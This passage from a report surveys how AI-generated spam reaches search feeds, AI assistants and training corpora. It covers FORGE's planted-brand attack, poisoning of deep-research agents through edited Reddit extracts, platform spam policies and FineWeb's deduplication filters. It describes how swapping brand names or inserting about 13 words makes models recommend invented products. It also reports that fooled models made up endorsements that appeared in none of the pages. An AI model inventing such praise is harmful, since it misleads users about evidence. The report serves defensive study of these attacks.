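The minus sign means that ANCE favoured machine-written text, as all four neural retrievers did on both collections. BM25 favoured human-written text, at +24% on the abstracts. The researchers called the neural retrievers' preference "source bias" and suggested that retrievers handle machine-written text more easily because it has lower perplexity. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) developed that explanation.

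In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) replicated the original result but noticed that all four retrievers had been trained on MS MARCO, whose labels mark which passages answer which queries. They therefore tested other retrievers before and after that training.

| Retriever | Collection | Before MS MARCO | After MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
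| Contriever | SciFact | +19.9% | −25.5% |
| Contriever | NQ320K | +17.7% | −22.6% |
| E5 | SciFact | −117.2% | −37.7% |
| E5 | NQ320K | +51.0% | −17.2% |
| AugTriever (TQGen+) | SciFact | −11.3% | −75.9% |
| AugTriever (TQGen+) | NQ320K | −95.6% | +7.4% |
| AugTriever (Hybrid-All) | SciFact | +8.4% | −71.4% |
| AugTriever (Hybrid-All) | NQ320K | −91.3% | −5.3% |

Four of the eight combinations favoured machine-written text before training on MS MARCO, and seven did afterwards. Xion and Nejdl conclude that MS MARCO consistently pushes retrievers towards machine-written text, which is too strong, because three of the eight moved the other way. The table does show, however, that the bias depends heavily on the training text and is not built into neural retrieval. Contriever's preference on NQ320K was +96.4% after training on the human-written passages and −49.7% after training on the machine-written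 versions.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections and reached a similar conclusion. The five retrievers trained mainly on labelled pairs of queries and relevant passages favoured machine-written text on every collection, while the other eight gave mixed results. The bias was modest. Averaged over the 70 results for these five retrievers, machine-written passages took about 55% of the top five places and human-written ones 45%, with higher places counting for more.

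It is still unclear what these retrievers respond to in the text. Huang, Bi and colleagues point out that the passages marked relevant in MS MARCO tend to have lower perplexity than the rest, as machine-written text does, so a retriever could learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance. But across 57.6 million query-passage pairs, the correlation between perplexity and a retriever's score was never stronger than −0.033, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation. Xion and Nejdl found that the passage a retriever could predict better got the higher score only about half the time.

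BM25's preference for human-written text also turned out to depend on circumstances. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, found it in all eight collections they tested when people had written the queries. When GPT-4 reworded the queries, the preference shrank in all eight and reversed in three. They explain this with a simpler relative of BM25 that adds up the log-probabilities of the query's words in a page:

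average score ≤ −KL(query words ‖ page words) + constant

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when queries and pages use words in the same proportions and grows as they differ. The formula only puts a ceiling on the score, so it doesn't prove that better-matched pages score higher. The measurements are more convincing, because the difference in divergence predicted the preference across four word-matching rankers, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.96.

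Word matching also explains why BM25 favoured the synthetic pages in the retrieval-collapse experiment, since their generator had included the right keywords. It matters for AI assistants too, because a model that writes its own search queries may word them more like machine-written pages.

Evidence is also mixed on whether models favour machine-written text among the sources they have retrieved. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026), an apparent preference disappeared when the researchers compared versions that kept the same amount of useful content. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that models can favour sources labelled as human-written. Commercial search engines also weigh links and many other signals, so a 55-to-45 preference in the laboratory may have little effect on their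 results.

### A fake brand in real search results

Spammers who promote a product need an AI assistant to retrieve their page and then recommend the product. After China's state broadcaster got chatbots to recommend an imaginary wristband, Luo and Chen built FORGE to measure how often such manipulation works (*One Polluted Page Is Enough*, 2026). They chose 225 kinds of product and service in 15 categories, from phones to restaurants in Shenzhen. For each, they wrote a request, usually for five recommendations, and saved ten pages from a live search.

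The main test replaced the leading real brand on each of the top three pages with the same invented one. Everything else stayed the same, including the address, the order of the pages and the surrounding praise. Each of 12 language models then received all ten pages and counted as fooled if its final answer included the invented brand. Of the fooled answers, 99% listed the brand as a recommendation rather than just mentioning it, for example in a warning. The models almost never produced one of the invented names without the altered pages.

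All 12 models failed some of the time, at an average rate of 42.7%. Rates ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Ministral-3R, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Larger models were not always safer, as Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about three times as often as Gemini 3 Flash. On average across the models, 24% of answers ranked the invented brand first.

To see how the number of pages affects the result, Luo and Chen tested six open-weight models on 45 digital products.

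| Altered pages among the ten | Lowest rate among six models | Highest rate among six models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 27% |
| 2 | 7% | 49% |
| 3 | 16% | 64% |
| 5 | 27% | 78% |
| 10 | 44% | 100% |

The single altered page in the first row was the top result. Moving it to any lower position reduced the average rate to between 1% and 4%. The paper's title, "One Polluted Page Is Enough", is therefore true only of a page in first place, and even there two of the six models were fooled 2% of the time. The test of single pages covered only digital products (including phones), the category with the lowest rate in the main test.

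When three pages were altered, models recommended the invented brand for 22.8% of requests about phones and computers and 81.7% of requests about dining. Luo and Chen repeated part of the test in English, with ten products in each of three categories. The categories ranked in the same order, with rates of 43% for smartphones, 58% for skincare and 87% for restaurants in San Francisco.

Swapping one name is a fairly weak attack. On a subset of 75 products, it worked 38% of the time, while replacing the three pages with machine-written reviews of the invented brand worked 78% of the time. Adding one promotional paragraph to each page and leaving the real brands in place worked 25% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception, as the full reviews worked less often on it than the name swap did (24% compared with 47%).

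### Reasoning and invented praise

In FORGE, writing out intermediate reasoning before answering made two open-weight language models worse at noticing unknown brands. Luo and Chen ran both models on the same 225 products with reasoning on and off. Switching it on raised the rate from 38.7% to 56.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 71.6% to 80.4% for GLM-4.6V-Flash. Everything else was held fixed, so this is good evidence that reasoning caused the increase in these two models. The size of the effect is less certain, since Qwen3.5-9B's rate in the main test was 45.8%.

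Among the six open-weight models, reasoning was longest when a model mentioned the invented brand but did not recommend it. The median was about 8,000 characters, compared with 1,400 when the model was fooled. Luo and Chen infer that only sustained scrutiny catches the fake. But a longer text is also more likely to mention any given brand, so length may partly explain why these answers fell into that group.

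Fooled answers also included made-up reasons to trust the brand. Asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 described the invented brand Langyu as "frequently recommended" in technical communities such as V2EX, a Chinese forum. DeepSeek V4 Pro called it the king of value and reputation. None of the three altered pages contained these claims. Fooled answers used such phrases 1.5 to 11 times as often as answers that left the brand out. Some of that difference may come from the subject, because people mention popularity more when describing restaurants than routers. The invented praise is a problem in either case, because it looks like evidence from several sources when the only source is a planted name.

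### Four defences and their costs

Luo and Chen tested four defences against the three-page attack.

| Defence | Effect on recommendations of the invented brand | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to distrust unfamiliar brands that lack independent support | Raised the rate by 10.5 percentage points on average | Made most of the closed models much worse |
| Keep only brands that the model also names without any web pages | Removed about 95% | Discarded 68% of recommendations of real brands |
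| Keep only brands that appear on at least four of the ten pages | Removed 90% | Discarded 63% of recommendations of real brands |
| Put professionally edited pages first and user-written pages last | Removed 17% (from 50.4% to 42.1% of answers) | Discarded no real brands |

The instruction barely affected the open-weight models, whose rate fell by an average of three points. But it raised the rate of the six closed models by 24 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 40% to 84%. Luo and Chen think the instruction draws a model's attention to a name it would otherwise have passed over. The wording may also have contributed, because it tells the model to exclude brands that lack support from several independent sources, and the invented brand appeared on the top three pages. If the model followed this literally, the fake could seem better supported than most real brands.

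*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) recommends prompting models to be sceptical as an easy first defence. The paper tested three open-weight models on questions with known answers or moral judgments, where a model can compare a false passage with what it learned in training. That might explain why it recommends scepticism. A new brand of screen protector, by contrast, does not contradict anything the model has learned.

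Checking brands against the model's memory is flawed because people use web search partly to find things the model has not learned. The effectiveness of the four-page rule depends on how many pages the attacker controls. Luo and Chen altered three pages, so a threshold of three removed only 2% of the fakes, and a threshold of four would presumably fail against an attacker who controls four.

Reordering the pages was the only one of the four defenses that helped without discarding real brands. It corrected 219 answers but spoiled 106 others, probably because it sometimes moved an altered page to the top. The researchers tested it only on the six open-weight models, and only against an attacker who did not expect it. An operator who knew the reordering rule could try to get around it by buying an established news site, as some content farms already have.

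### Why rankers rejected false pages and recommenders accepted fake brands

The LLM ranker in the retrieval-collapse experiment let in almost no misleading pages, but the models in FORGE often recommended invented brands. One explanation is that a model resists false text only if it has already learned something that contradicts it.

FORGE offers some support for this. Luo and Chen asked the six open-weight models to recommend brands without giving them any web pages, and measured how much their lists overlapped. The lists would overlap if the models had all learned the same leading brands. The models were harder to fool in categories where their lists overlapped more (r = −0.65 across the 15 categories), and overlap accounts for about 42% of the variation between categories in how easily they were fooled.

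But the saved pages also differ between categories. Ten pages about phones had an average of 6.8 different leading brands, while ten pages about skincare had 9.5. Almost every skincare page therefore favoured a different brand, so an invented brand on three pages easily became the most common one. The number of real brands in the saved pages predicted the rate slightly better than the models' learned knowledge did (average rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.57 in four models). The models may have been following the most common brand in the pages rather than relying on what they had learned.

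Other results show that a model's prior knowledge is often not enough to protect it from false content. In the English test, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the invented phone brand for nine of the ten products, although a model of that size has certainly learned the names of the main phone makers. Becker and colleagues found that one relevant false passage reduced a model's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, which means that the model failed questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a single plausible false article at the top of the search results made the accuracy of six leading models fall sharply. The models had unrestricted access to truthful pages but rarely searched further.

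Models do not always need prior knowledge to resist irrelevant passages. In Becker and colleagues' tests, such passages typically lowered scores by at most six points, whether or not the model had learned anything that contradicted them. This fits the retrieval-collapse experiment, where relevance alone could have kept the misleading pages out.

The word "only" therefore makes the explanation wrong, although knowledge probably helps. The results better fit the explanation that false text succeeds when it is relevant, appears near the top and has little competition from the model's memory or other pages. The misleading pages in the retrieval-collapse experiment were probably less relevant and faced ten strong competitors. The altered pages in FORGE were real search results with one name changed, and they already held the top places.

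The two tasks also differ in how easily a false page can succeed. A factual question usually has one right answer, while a request for five restaurants has many, so an invented name needs to take only one of five places. Running FORGE's altered pages through an LLM ranker would directly test whether it filters them out. It probably would not, because an article with a different brand name is as relevant to the query as the original.

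### Whether the pages would rank on the live web

FORGE starts after the hardest step for a spammer, which is getting a page to rank. An altered page inherits the rank that a real page earned through its links, age and reputation, and nothing in the test could remove it as spam. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that also starts after this step. Rewriting sellers' pages in 600 recommendation cases raised the rate at which models recommended flawed products by up to 83.2 percentage points. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes a similar test in which the agent's first search always leads to results that the attacker can manipulate. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports that inserting one misleading document into the work of research agents raised the average share of false conclusions from 0% to 54.7%.

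These figures all assume that the page has been found, so the risk to a reader also depends on how often that happens. If a spammer's page ranks first for one request in 200 and a model then recommends the product 27% of the time, the spammer succeeds in about 0.14% of requests. If the page ranks first for one request in five, the spammer succeeds in 5.4%. Both ranking frequencies are invented for illustration, and laboratory tests cannot measure the real ones.

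In 52.4% of Luo and Chen's searches, the first result came from a site where anyone can post, such as a forum or blog platform. Spammers can use such a site's reputation instead of building their own, although a new post will not necessarily rank as well as the one found. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) also examines how vulnerable such sources are.

The live-web benchmark in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* tests ranking by asking assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini for the best product in a category that includes one of the benchmark's fictional brands. Each brand has an original page and rewritten versions with the same specifications, so a difference in rank should mostly reflect the rewriting. The categories are deliberately uncommon to avoid interference from real brands, but this also removes most of the competition a spammer would face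 when promoting a phone or a face cream.

Observations of live assistants suggest that many of the tricks being sold have little effect. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), pages whose titles and paragraphs match people's questions get more citations. Lists of frequently asked questions, summary boxes and author boxes seemed to help only when different websites were compared, which suggests that sites that use them are stronger in other ways. However, an ordinary spammer can easily match a page to a question, and the generator in the retrieval-collapse experiment did something similar with keywords.

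Customers can already buy placement. *GEOHunter* (2026) ordered articles for a fictitious company, and two accounts on Chinese content platforms published them. It then searched for other clients named in those accounts' articles, which led to more accounts. It counted an account as part of the network only if its posting pattern showed coordination. A published article must still rank before an AI assistant can repeat it.

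## Spam policies and other defences for feeds

Companies that run feeds rely on signals that software can easily measure, such as how much a site publishes, what else it has published and how readers react, because nobody checks every article before a feed shows it. Readers have a few defences of their own. Much of the evidence that these defences work comes from the people who built them.

### A rule about purpose and scale

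Google's older spam rule banned "automatically generated content". According to Rijo, Google's John Mueller said in April 2022 that text from machine-learning tools broke this rule. The rule became unworkable once language models could write fluently and a light edit could disguise their output. Google's guidance of February 2023 allowed appropriate use of AI but forbade automation used mainly to manipulate rankings. The scaled content abuse rule of March 2024 applies regardless of who or what wrote the pages.

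Google gives five examples of the abuse:

- using AI to produce many pages that add no value
- copying feeds, search results or other sites, including through translation or swapped synonyms
- stitching together passages from different pages
- spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are
- publishing keyword-filled pages that make little sense

The fourth example fits the French operators with more than 20 sites each, but detecting it requires finding out who owns each site. A vague guide to household cleaning is also unremarkable unless the same site has, say, 5,000 of them. Google therefore tells its quality raters, whose scores it uses to evaluate its systems, to examine several pages before giving such a site the lowest rating. Montti (2026) reports in *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* that filters that judge only content may no longer be enough to catch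 AI-generated spam.

Google enforces the rule partly through SpamBrain, its machine-learning system, which demotes sites without notifying their owners. Human reviewers can also impose a manual action, which comes with a written notice and a right of appeal.

When Google announced the rule, Elizabeth Tucker, a director of product management, projected that low-quality, unoriginal content in search results would fall by 40%. This was Google's forecast of its own success, and outsiders can't check it without knowing which results the company counts as low-quality. Rijo also describes the startup Causal, which used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the topics covered by a rival's spreadsheet tutorials. Causal's traffic fell 69%, from about 610,000 visits in early October 2023 to 190,000 by mid-December. The fall came before the new rule, so it shows at most that Google could already demote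 such pages.

Sites that violate Google's spam policies can lose adverts as well as readers, because Google's publisher policies forbid Google-served adverts on the violating pages. Since December 2024, Google Ads has also rejected adverts that lead to sites removed from Search by a manual action. These rules should hurt content farms that depend on advertising. But Google's AdSense placed many of the adverts on the sites Next listed, so the publisher policies evidently did not keep adverts off all of them.

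### Ranking changes in Discover

Google had promised a fix after the British cases, and on 5 February 2026 it released a broad update to Discover's ranking. Google (2026) said the update aimed to show more articles from websites based in the reader's country, less clickbait, and more original, in-depth articles from sites with expertise in the subject.

Google's systems estimate a site's expertise separately for each topic, using the site's own content. A local newspaper with a gardening section could count as an expert on gardening, while a film-review site with one gardening article probably would not. Both the location test and the expertise test should count against a French operator who publishes British pension stories on a lapsed solar company's domain. But neither involves checking whether the stories are true. If the operator bought a British domain and published hundreds of pension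 articles, the software might treat the site as a specialist.

Google said its testing showed that people found Discover more useful after the update, but it gave no figures. The update began with English-language users in the United States and was to reach other countries and languages over several months.

Google presented a more direct measure at an event in Zurich on 4 December 2026. It said on one slide that Discover had "aligned to Search signals that precisely target AI slop", according to *Google Discover Combats AI Slop With Search Signals* (Schwartz, 2026). A year earlier, Andy Almeida's slide had described only minimal alignment with Search. Almeida nodded when Search Engine Roundtable asked at the time whether the team was balancing exposure for little-known publishers against the risk of spam. The new approach seems to shift that balance towards keeping spam out.

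Schwartz suspects that Discover's articles are often too new for many of Search's ranking signals. Google could still use what it already knows about the website if a content farm has a months-long history of scaled content abuse, but a two-week-old site has no such history.

The slides also described an "eligibility gate". *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* (Southern, 2026) describes this as a check that filters out policy violations and low-quality content. An attendee quoted by Schwartz said that Google filters low-quality pages after checking for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness (E-E-A-T). Only "safe & trusted" content becomes eligible. Invented authors could still help a content farm pass.

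According to Google, "user feedback reports and negative card interactions decreased substantially" after the alignment. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after result for any of these changes, but Google gave no numbers. The measure also depends on readers recognising bad content. They may dismiss a story with an absurd headline, but someone who believes a story about a £500 winter payment has no reason to report it. Complaints could therefore fall while the most convincing false stories stayed in the feed.

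### Nine French sites

Google removed nine French sites from Discover on the night of 3 to 4 November 2026. They had supplied about 2% of the articles that Discover served in France, according to figures from the tracking service 1492.vision, which Next reported and Le Fil IA repeated. Next's list contains about 20,000 sites, so very few penalties can affect a noticeable part of the feed. But 1492.vision tracks only a sample of a personalised feed, and nobody has reported what replaced the nine sites. Some of the replacements may be other content farms.

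Four of the nine used web addresses belonging to the newspapers Ouest-France and 20 Minutes, such as pause-maison.ouest-france.fr, although a subcontractor ran them. A reader who checked the address would have found a well-known newspaper. Google has a separate rule against site reputation abuse, its term for publishing outsiders' content on an established site to exploit that site's ranking. This rule has applied to Discover since May 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *PSA* (2024), so having a rule evidently does not ensure quick enforcement.

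In an email to one of the publishers, Google cited scaled content abuse, cloaking, and "repeated or flagrant" breaches of its spam rules. The publishers must overhaul their content before they can ask for another review.

The penalties followed three changes to Google's rules in early October. According to Le Fil IA, the changes penalise invented author profiles, require publishers to check AI-generated content by hand for accuracy, and favour human work over automatically produced pages. This partly reverses the 2024 principle, because how a page is made matters again. On 30 October, Next asked Google whether these sites complied with the new rules, and the sites disappeared less than a week later. Press attention may have prompted the review, though Google could already have been working on it.

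The later a penalty comes, the less it costs a content farm. At the invented prices used earlier, 100,000 machine-written pages cost $5,000 and each visit earns one cent, so the site needs 500,000 visits to recover its costs. If Discover sends it 50,000 visitors a day, that takes ten days, and the operator keeps a profit if the site is removed after that. Eight of the nine French sites had regularly appeared in 1492.vision's top ten for AI-generated news, so they had probably recovered their costs long before.

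### Spam rules for AI answers

Google's spam rules now also forbid attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses" in Search. TechWyse's *Google’s June Spam Update Is Complete* (2026) reports that a worldwide spam update ran from 24 to 26 June. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* says the update enforced existing rules, including this one. Google has not explained how it will detect such manipulation, and has not clearly distinguished it from ordinary marketing. Search Engine Roundtable warned that common tips for getting a brand into AI answers might now break the rules.

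Google can penalise a spammer's own site, but it can do much less about a comment the spammer leaves on someone else's. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, a paper from Cornell Tech, examines this tactic using agents that run many searches and write a long report with citations. The researchers gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants near Austin. Pages that ordinary users can write on, mostly on sites such as Reddit, made up 17–23% of the web addresses the agents retrieved, and the same few pages recurred across different questions on a topic.

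The researchers then intercepted the agents' search results and edited the short extract from one of those recurring pages, adding about 13 words that recommended an invented product or service. They did not change anything on the live web.

| Agent | Searches returned the altered extract | Report named the invented product, if returned | Report named it, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
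| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

No report named the product unless a search had returned the altered extract, so the last column is the other two multiplied together (for Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307). Because the first column measures how often that happened, this test is more realistic than most laboratory attacks, which assume that the assistant has already found the spammer's page. It still favours the attacker, because the researchers chose the pages after watching which ones the agents retrieved, and a real search engine might leave the planted words out of its extract. When they put a longer passage at the end of whole Reddit threads and altered up to three pages per topic, the overall rates were 18–31%.

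The first of several defences the researchers considered was to block eight sites that carry user-written content. This stops attacks through those sites, but it also removes honest advice. With the sites blocked, Co-STORM retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its average quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers conclude that blocking degrades the reports, which is plausible, but such a small drop is weak evidence for it. They point out that their scores mostly reflect how well the language model writes and may not capture the loss of first-hand experience.

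A language model could also screen each retrieved extract. This would add 33–61% to the number of model calls, or 7–11% if it screened only user-written pages. The paper does not measure how many planted recommendations such a screen would catch.

Filters based on perplexity, which take less compute, did poorly. The researchers compared 300 altered extracts with 300 genuine ones, using three measures of how predictable the text was. The measures scored between 0.62 and 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Older attacks on retrieval systems often used garbled text, so the usual filter removes passages with high perplexity. Here the planted text was more fluent than the genuine posts, so that filter would remove more of the genuine ones.

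The last defence was to look for signs of manipulation in the finished report. Manipulated reports closely resembled clean reports on the same question, more so than clean reports on different questions resembled one another. This is unsurprising, since answers to the same question should be similar, and two clean reports on the same question would have made a better baseline. In practice, a defender would not have a clean report for comparison.

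Moderators can act earlier by deleting the comment. After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a forum on medical supplements said people were already trying this kind of manipulation, and changed their practices. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements. Altering one page put a non-existent compound into 10% of the reports.

### Tools for readers

Next's browser extension uses a list that a journalist updates by hand, according to the developer's reply to Citoyen_concerné in *Alerte sur les sites GenAI のレビュー*. The list can therefore reflect evidence that no single page contains, such as shared ownership, but the warning appears after the reader has tapped the headline.

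Few people use the browser extension that warns about AI-generated sites. ChromeBoard's *Alerte Sur Les Sites Gena* lists just over 3,000 users of the Chrome version in November 2025, about one for every 5,000 people who visited the measured AI-generated sites in France the month before. People who install it are also probably more careful than most.

The extension's developer acknowledges that false positives are impossible to eliminate. In a reply on Mozilla's user review page, *Đánh giá cho Alerte sur les sites GenAI*, the developer explained that sites flagged by mistake go onto a list of exceptions, which had grown from 34 to 41 domains. The count doesn't measure the error rate, because it includes only mistakes that someone noticed and reported. The extension also warns about imitation web addresses, and the reply doesn't separate the two kinds of warning.

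Source ratings, such as NewsGuard's, apply a person's judgment of a publisher to everything it publishes. They work best for established outlets whose owners have not changed and worst for new sites, which nobody has rated yet. Grossman and colleagues found ratings for only about half of the sources they looked up.

Google's Preferred Sources feature lets readers select outlets they want to see more of in Top Stories, the group of news articles in search results. Stein and Zaidi (2025) report in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* that users had chosen nearly 90,000 different sources by December 2025, and that they clicked on a chosen site twice as often on average. The higher click rate could mean that the feature changes what people read, or that people choose sites they are starting to read more. It is not evidence that they read fewer false stories, since a reader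 can prefer a content farm. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Merges Preferred Sources & Discover Follows Into Favorites* that a single feature called Favorites will extend these choices to Discover and AI answers.

Provenance labels record how a file was made. Content Credentials are signed records that an AI image generator or camera can attach to a picture, and SynthID is a watermark that Google's AI tools embed in their output. Slop Squash, a small browser extension, checks for both and presents its flags as "a best guess, not a verdict". A valid signature is much better evidence of origin than a classifier's score. A missing label proves little, because many tools don't attach one and people can remove them. Labels also don't establish whether a story is true, since a genuine photograph of a pensioner can illustrate a story about an invented payment.

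### Publishers caught by mistake

Google's 2024 rule allows a newspaper to use AI to translate its own reporting, since the newspaper is not producing pages mainly to manipulate rankings. The October 2026 requirement to check AI-generated content by hand is stricter. Le Fil IA openly states that it uses AI, links to the original reporting and publishes corrections. It would still breach the requirement as the site itself describes it, because AI agents write its articles, a second model checks the sources and nobody reads the result before publication.

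So would digne-infos.fr, the local news site whose legal notice Acrimed quotes. Both sites are proper targets if Google wants to keep unchecked text out of Discover, but poor ones if it wants to stop deception, because they disclose what their less honest competitors conceal. A rule about human checking is also easiest to enforce against publishers who admit that they do none, which gives the others a reason not to admit it.

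Mistakes in enforcing these policies can be expensive for publishers. Discover is the largest source of traffic for news sites, according to Le Fil IA, and a publisher that loses its place there may lose its Google adverts too. Google tells publishers when it takes manual action against them, but a publisher that SpamBrain demotes by mistake may see only a fall in traffic, which could have many other causes. Google has not published how often it reverses penalties on appeal, a figure that would give a rough idea of how often its reviewers are wrong.

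### What outsiders could measure

Google's claim that Search is "99% spam-free" is hard to interpret without knowing what the company counts. It could mean 99% of results shown or 99% of results clicked. If it means results shown, and spam is spread evenly, a page of ten results has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one spam result (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Spam is not spread evenly, so some searches would return much more spam than others.

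To check the figure, outsiders would need a random sample of real searches and the results Google showed for them, along with Google's definition of spam and raters to apply it. Estimating a spam rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes roughly 9,500 results (1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.002²). Outsiders could afford to label that many, but only Google has the searches to sample from. Accurate labelling matters as much as sample size, because if the raters missed half the spam, a true rate of 2% would look like 1%.

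Audience data offer an independent but indirect check. Journal du Net's *Près de 4 français sur 10 consultent des sites d'information* (2026) reports that Médiamétrie's second study of AI-generated news sites in France counted 23 million visitors in April 2026, or 39.1% of the population. The first study had found about a quarter of the population. Most of the increase seems to come from a change in the list of sites, which now also included sites that MSN recommended. The sites on the new list already had 21.9 million visitors in April 2025, so their audience grew by only 5% in a year.

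This modest growth does not suggest that Google's promised fix had much effect in France by then, but it is a poor test of the fix. The February update may not have reached French users by April, and some visitors came through MSN. The researchers also chose sites that had already succeeded, so they would have missed any new farm that Google had kept out of the feed.

The gradual release of the February update offered a better test. Researchers could have recorded what Discover showed to similar readers in the United States, which got the update first, and in Britain, which got it later. For example, if false stories had fallen from 6% to 4% of articles in the United States and from 6% to 5.5% in Britain over the same weeks, the update's estimated effect would be a reduction of 1.5 percentage points. Subtracting the British change removes whatever affected both countries. Nobody seems to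 have published such a comparison. Commercial trackers may still have enough records to attempt one, but the stories would need checking by hand.

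## Filters that guard training data

Companies that run feeds can use a site's history and its readers' reactions to keep spam out. Developers who build a pretraining corpus from Common Crawl usually have only the text of each page, and there are too many pages for anyone to read, so they run them through a series of automatic filters. One of the best-documented corpora made this way is FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of English text that the AI company Hugging Face filtered from 96 Common Crawl archives. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) describes the filters and the experiments used to develop them.

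One way to choose between versions of a filter is to train small language models on the text that each version lets through, then compare the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. In this approach, text is low-quality if it lowers the scores. A false article about a pension payment might not lower them, because the tests are unlikely to cover the payment.

### FineWeb step by step

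Suppose the invented pension article has reached Common Crawl. The first filter checks its URL against a blocklist. The list is meant to remove adult content rather than spam, so a content farm can pass.

Next, a program extracts the main text from the page's code. Common Crawl supplies a text version of each page, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too many menus and other boilerplate. Extraction probably also removes the adverts around the pension article, which are among the few visible signs that something is wrong with it.

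A language classifier then keeps pages that score at least 0.65 for English. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of documents pass and describes a multilingual successor built from the other 60%.

The next rules, which come from an earlier corpus called MassiveText, check how many words a page has, whether it contains common words such as "the", and how much it repeats itself. They should catch the pages that spammers made in 2004 by repeating one keyword or pasting in a dictionary. The pension article passes because it is made of ordinary sentences.

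Penedo and colleagues then removed near-duplicates and applied two sets of formatting rules. The first set comes from C4, a corpus from 2019, and drops very short pages and pages with placeholder text or curly brackets, which are a sign of computer code. They left out C4's strictest rule, which keeps only lines that end in punctuation, because it would have removed about 30% of the text. They designed the second set themselves to catch pages made up largely of short, repeated or unpunctuated lines.

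| Step | Main target | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Adult sites | Not reported |
| Text extraction | Menus and boilerplate | Not reported |
| Language identification | Text that is not in English | About 60% of documents |
| MassiveText rules | Repetition, symbols, word lists | Not reported |
| Near-duplicate removal | Mirrors, copies, templated pages | 44% of tokens (36 to 20 trillion) |
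| C4 rules | Placeholder text, code, very short pages | About 7% of tokens in a test |
| FineWeb's own rules | Lists, page furniture, repeated lines | About 22% of tokens in a test |
| Educational classifier (FineWeb-Edu only) | Text of little use for teaching | 92% of what remains |

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, rebuilt three public pipelines and ran 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl pages through each. FineWeb's pipeline kept 8.7% of the pages, C4's kept 15.3%, and DCLM's, which also uses a quality classifier, kept 0.2%. Only 28.1% of the pages were in English, so FineWeb's filters kept roughly three in ten English pages. They would keep a smaller share of a full archive, because a sample this small contains few duplicates to remove.

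### How near-duplicate removal works

FineWeb's pipeline lists every run of five consecutive words on each page. The similarity of two pages, s, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across the two pages combined. With billions of pages, there are too many pairs to compare directly, so the pipeline uses a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random, and the pipeline records only the smallest number for each page. Two pages have the same smallest number with probability s, because every run is equally likely to produce the smallest number and the pages match only if they share that run.

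The pipeline repeats this with 112 hash functions and divides the results into 14 groups of eight. It treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. With b groups of r numbers, the probabilities are:

- all the numbers in one group agree: s^r
- at least one number in that group differs: 1 − s^r
- no group agrees completely: (1 − s^r)^b
- at least one group agrees completely: 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

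The last line gives 1 − (1 − 0.75⁸)¹⁴ = 77% for pages that are 75% alike and 1 − (1 − 0.5⁸)¹⁴ = 5.3% for pages that are 50% alike.

Pages that are "50% alike" can look almost identical to a human reader, because changing one word changes all five runs that contain it. Suppose a spammer replaces every fifteenth word with a synonym. In each stretch of 15 runs, five change and ten stay the same. The two versions together contain 20 distinct runs and share ten of them, so they are 50% alike. The other rows of this table are calculated the same way.

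| Words replaced | Similarity | Chance of removal as a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 35 | 75% | 77% |
| 1 in 15 | 50% | 5.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 33% | 0.2% |

A language model that paraphrases an article usually changes far more than one word in ten, and a translation shares hardly any runs of words with its source. The paraphrased and translated news that Manach found on French sites would therefore pass this filter as original. More computing power alone would not help. RefinedWeb, an older corpus, used 450 groups of 20 numbers because its developers wanted a sharper cut-off. By the formula, those settings have a 76% chance of detecting a pair of pages that are 75% similar, but only a 0.04% chance at 50% similarity.

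The filter does better against a site that publishes hundreds of variants of one text. If pages A and B both match page C, the pipeline puts all three in one cluster, even if A and B do not match each other. It then keeps one page from the cluster at random, so a content farm's exact copy of a newspaper article is as likely to survive as the original.

### Rules based on the junk of 2013

Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 archives, working backwards from the newest. This left only 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on them hardly improved. In an archive from 2013, the process had removed 90% of the text, and the remaining 10% was worse than the text removed, with more adverts, incoherent keyword lists and bad formatting. A likely reason is that good pages stay online and reappear in later archives, while junk often appears only once. The team therefore removed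 duplicates only within each archive.

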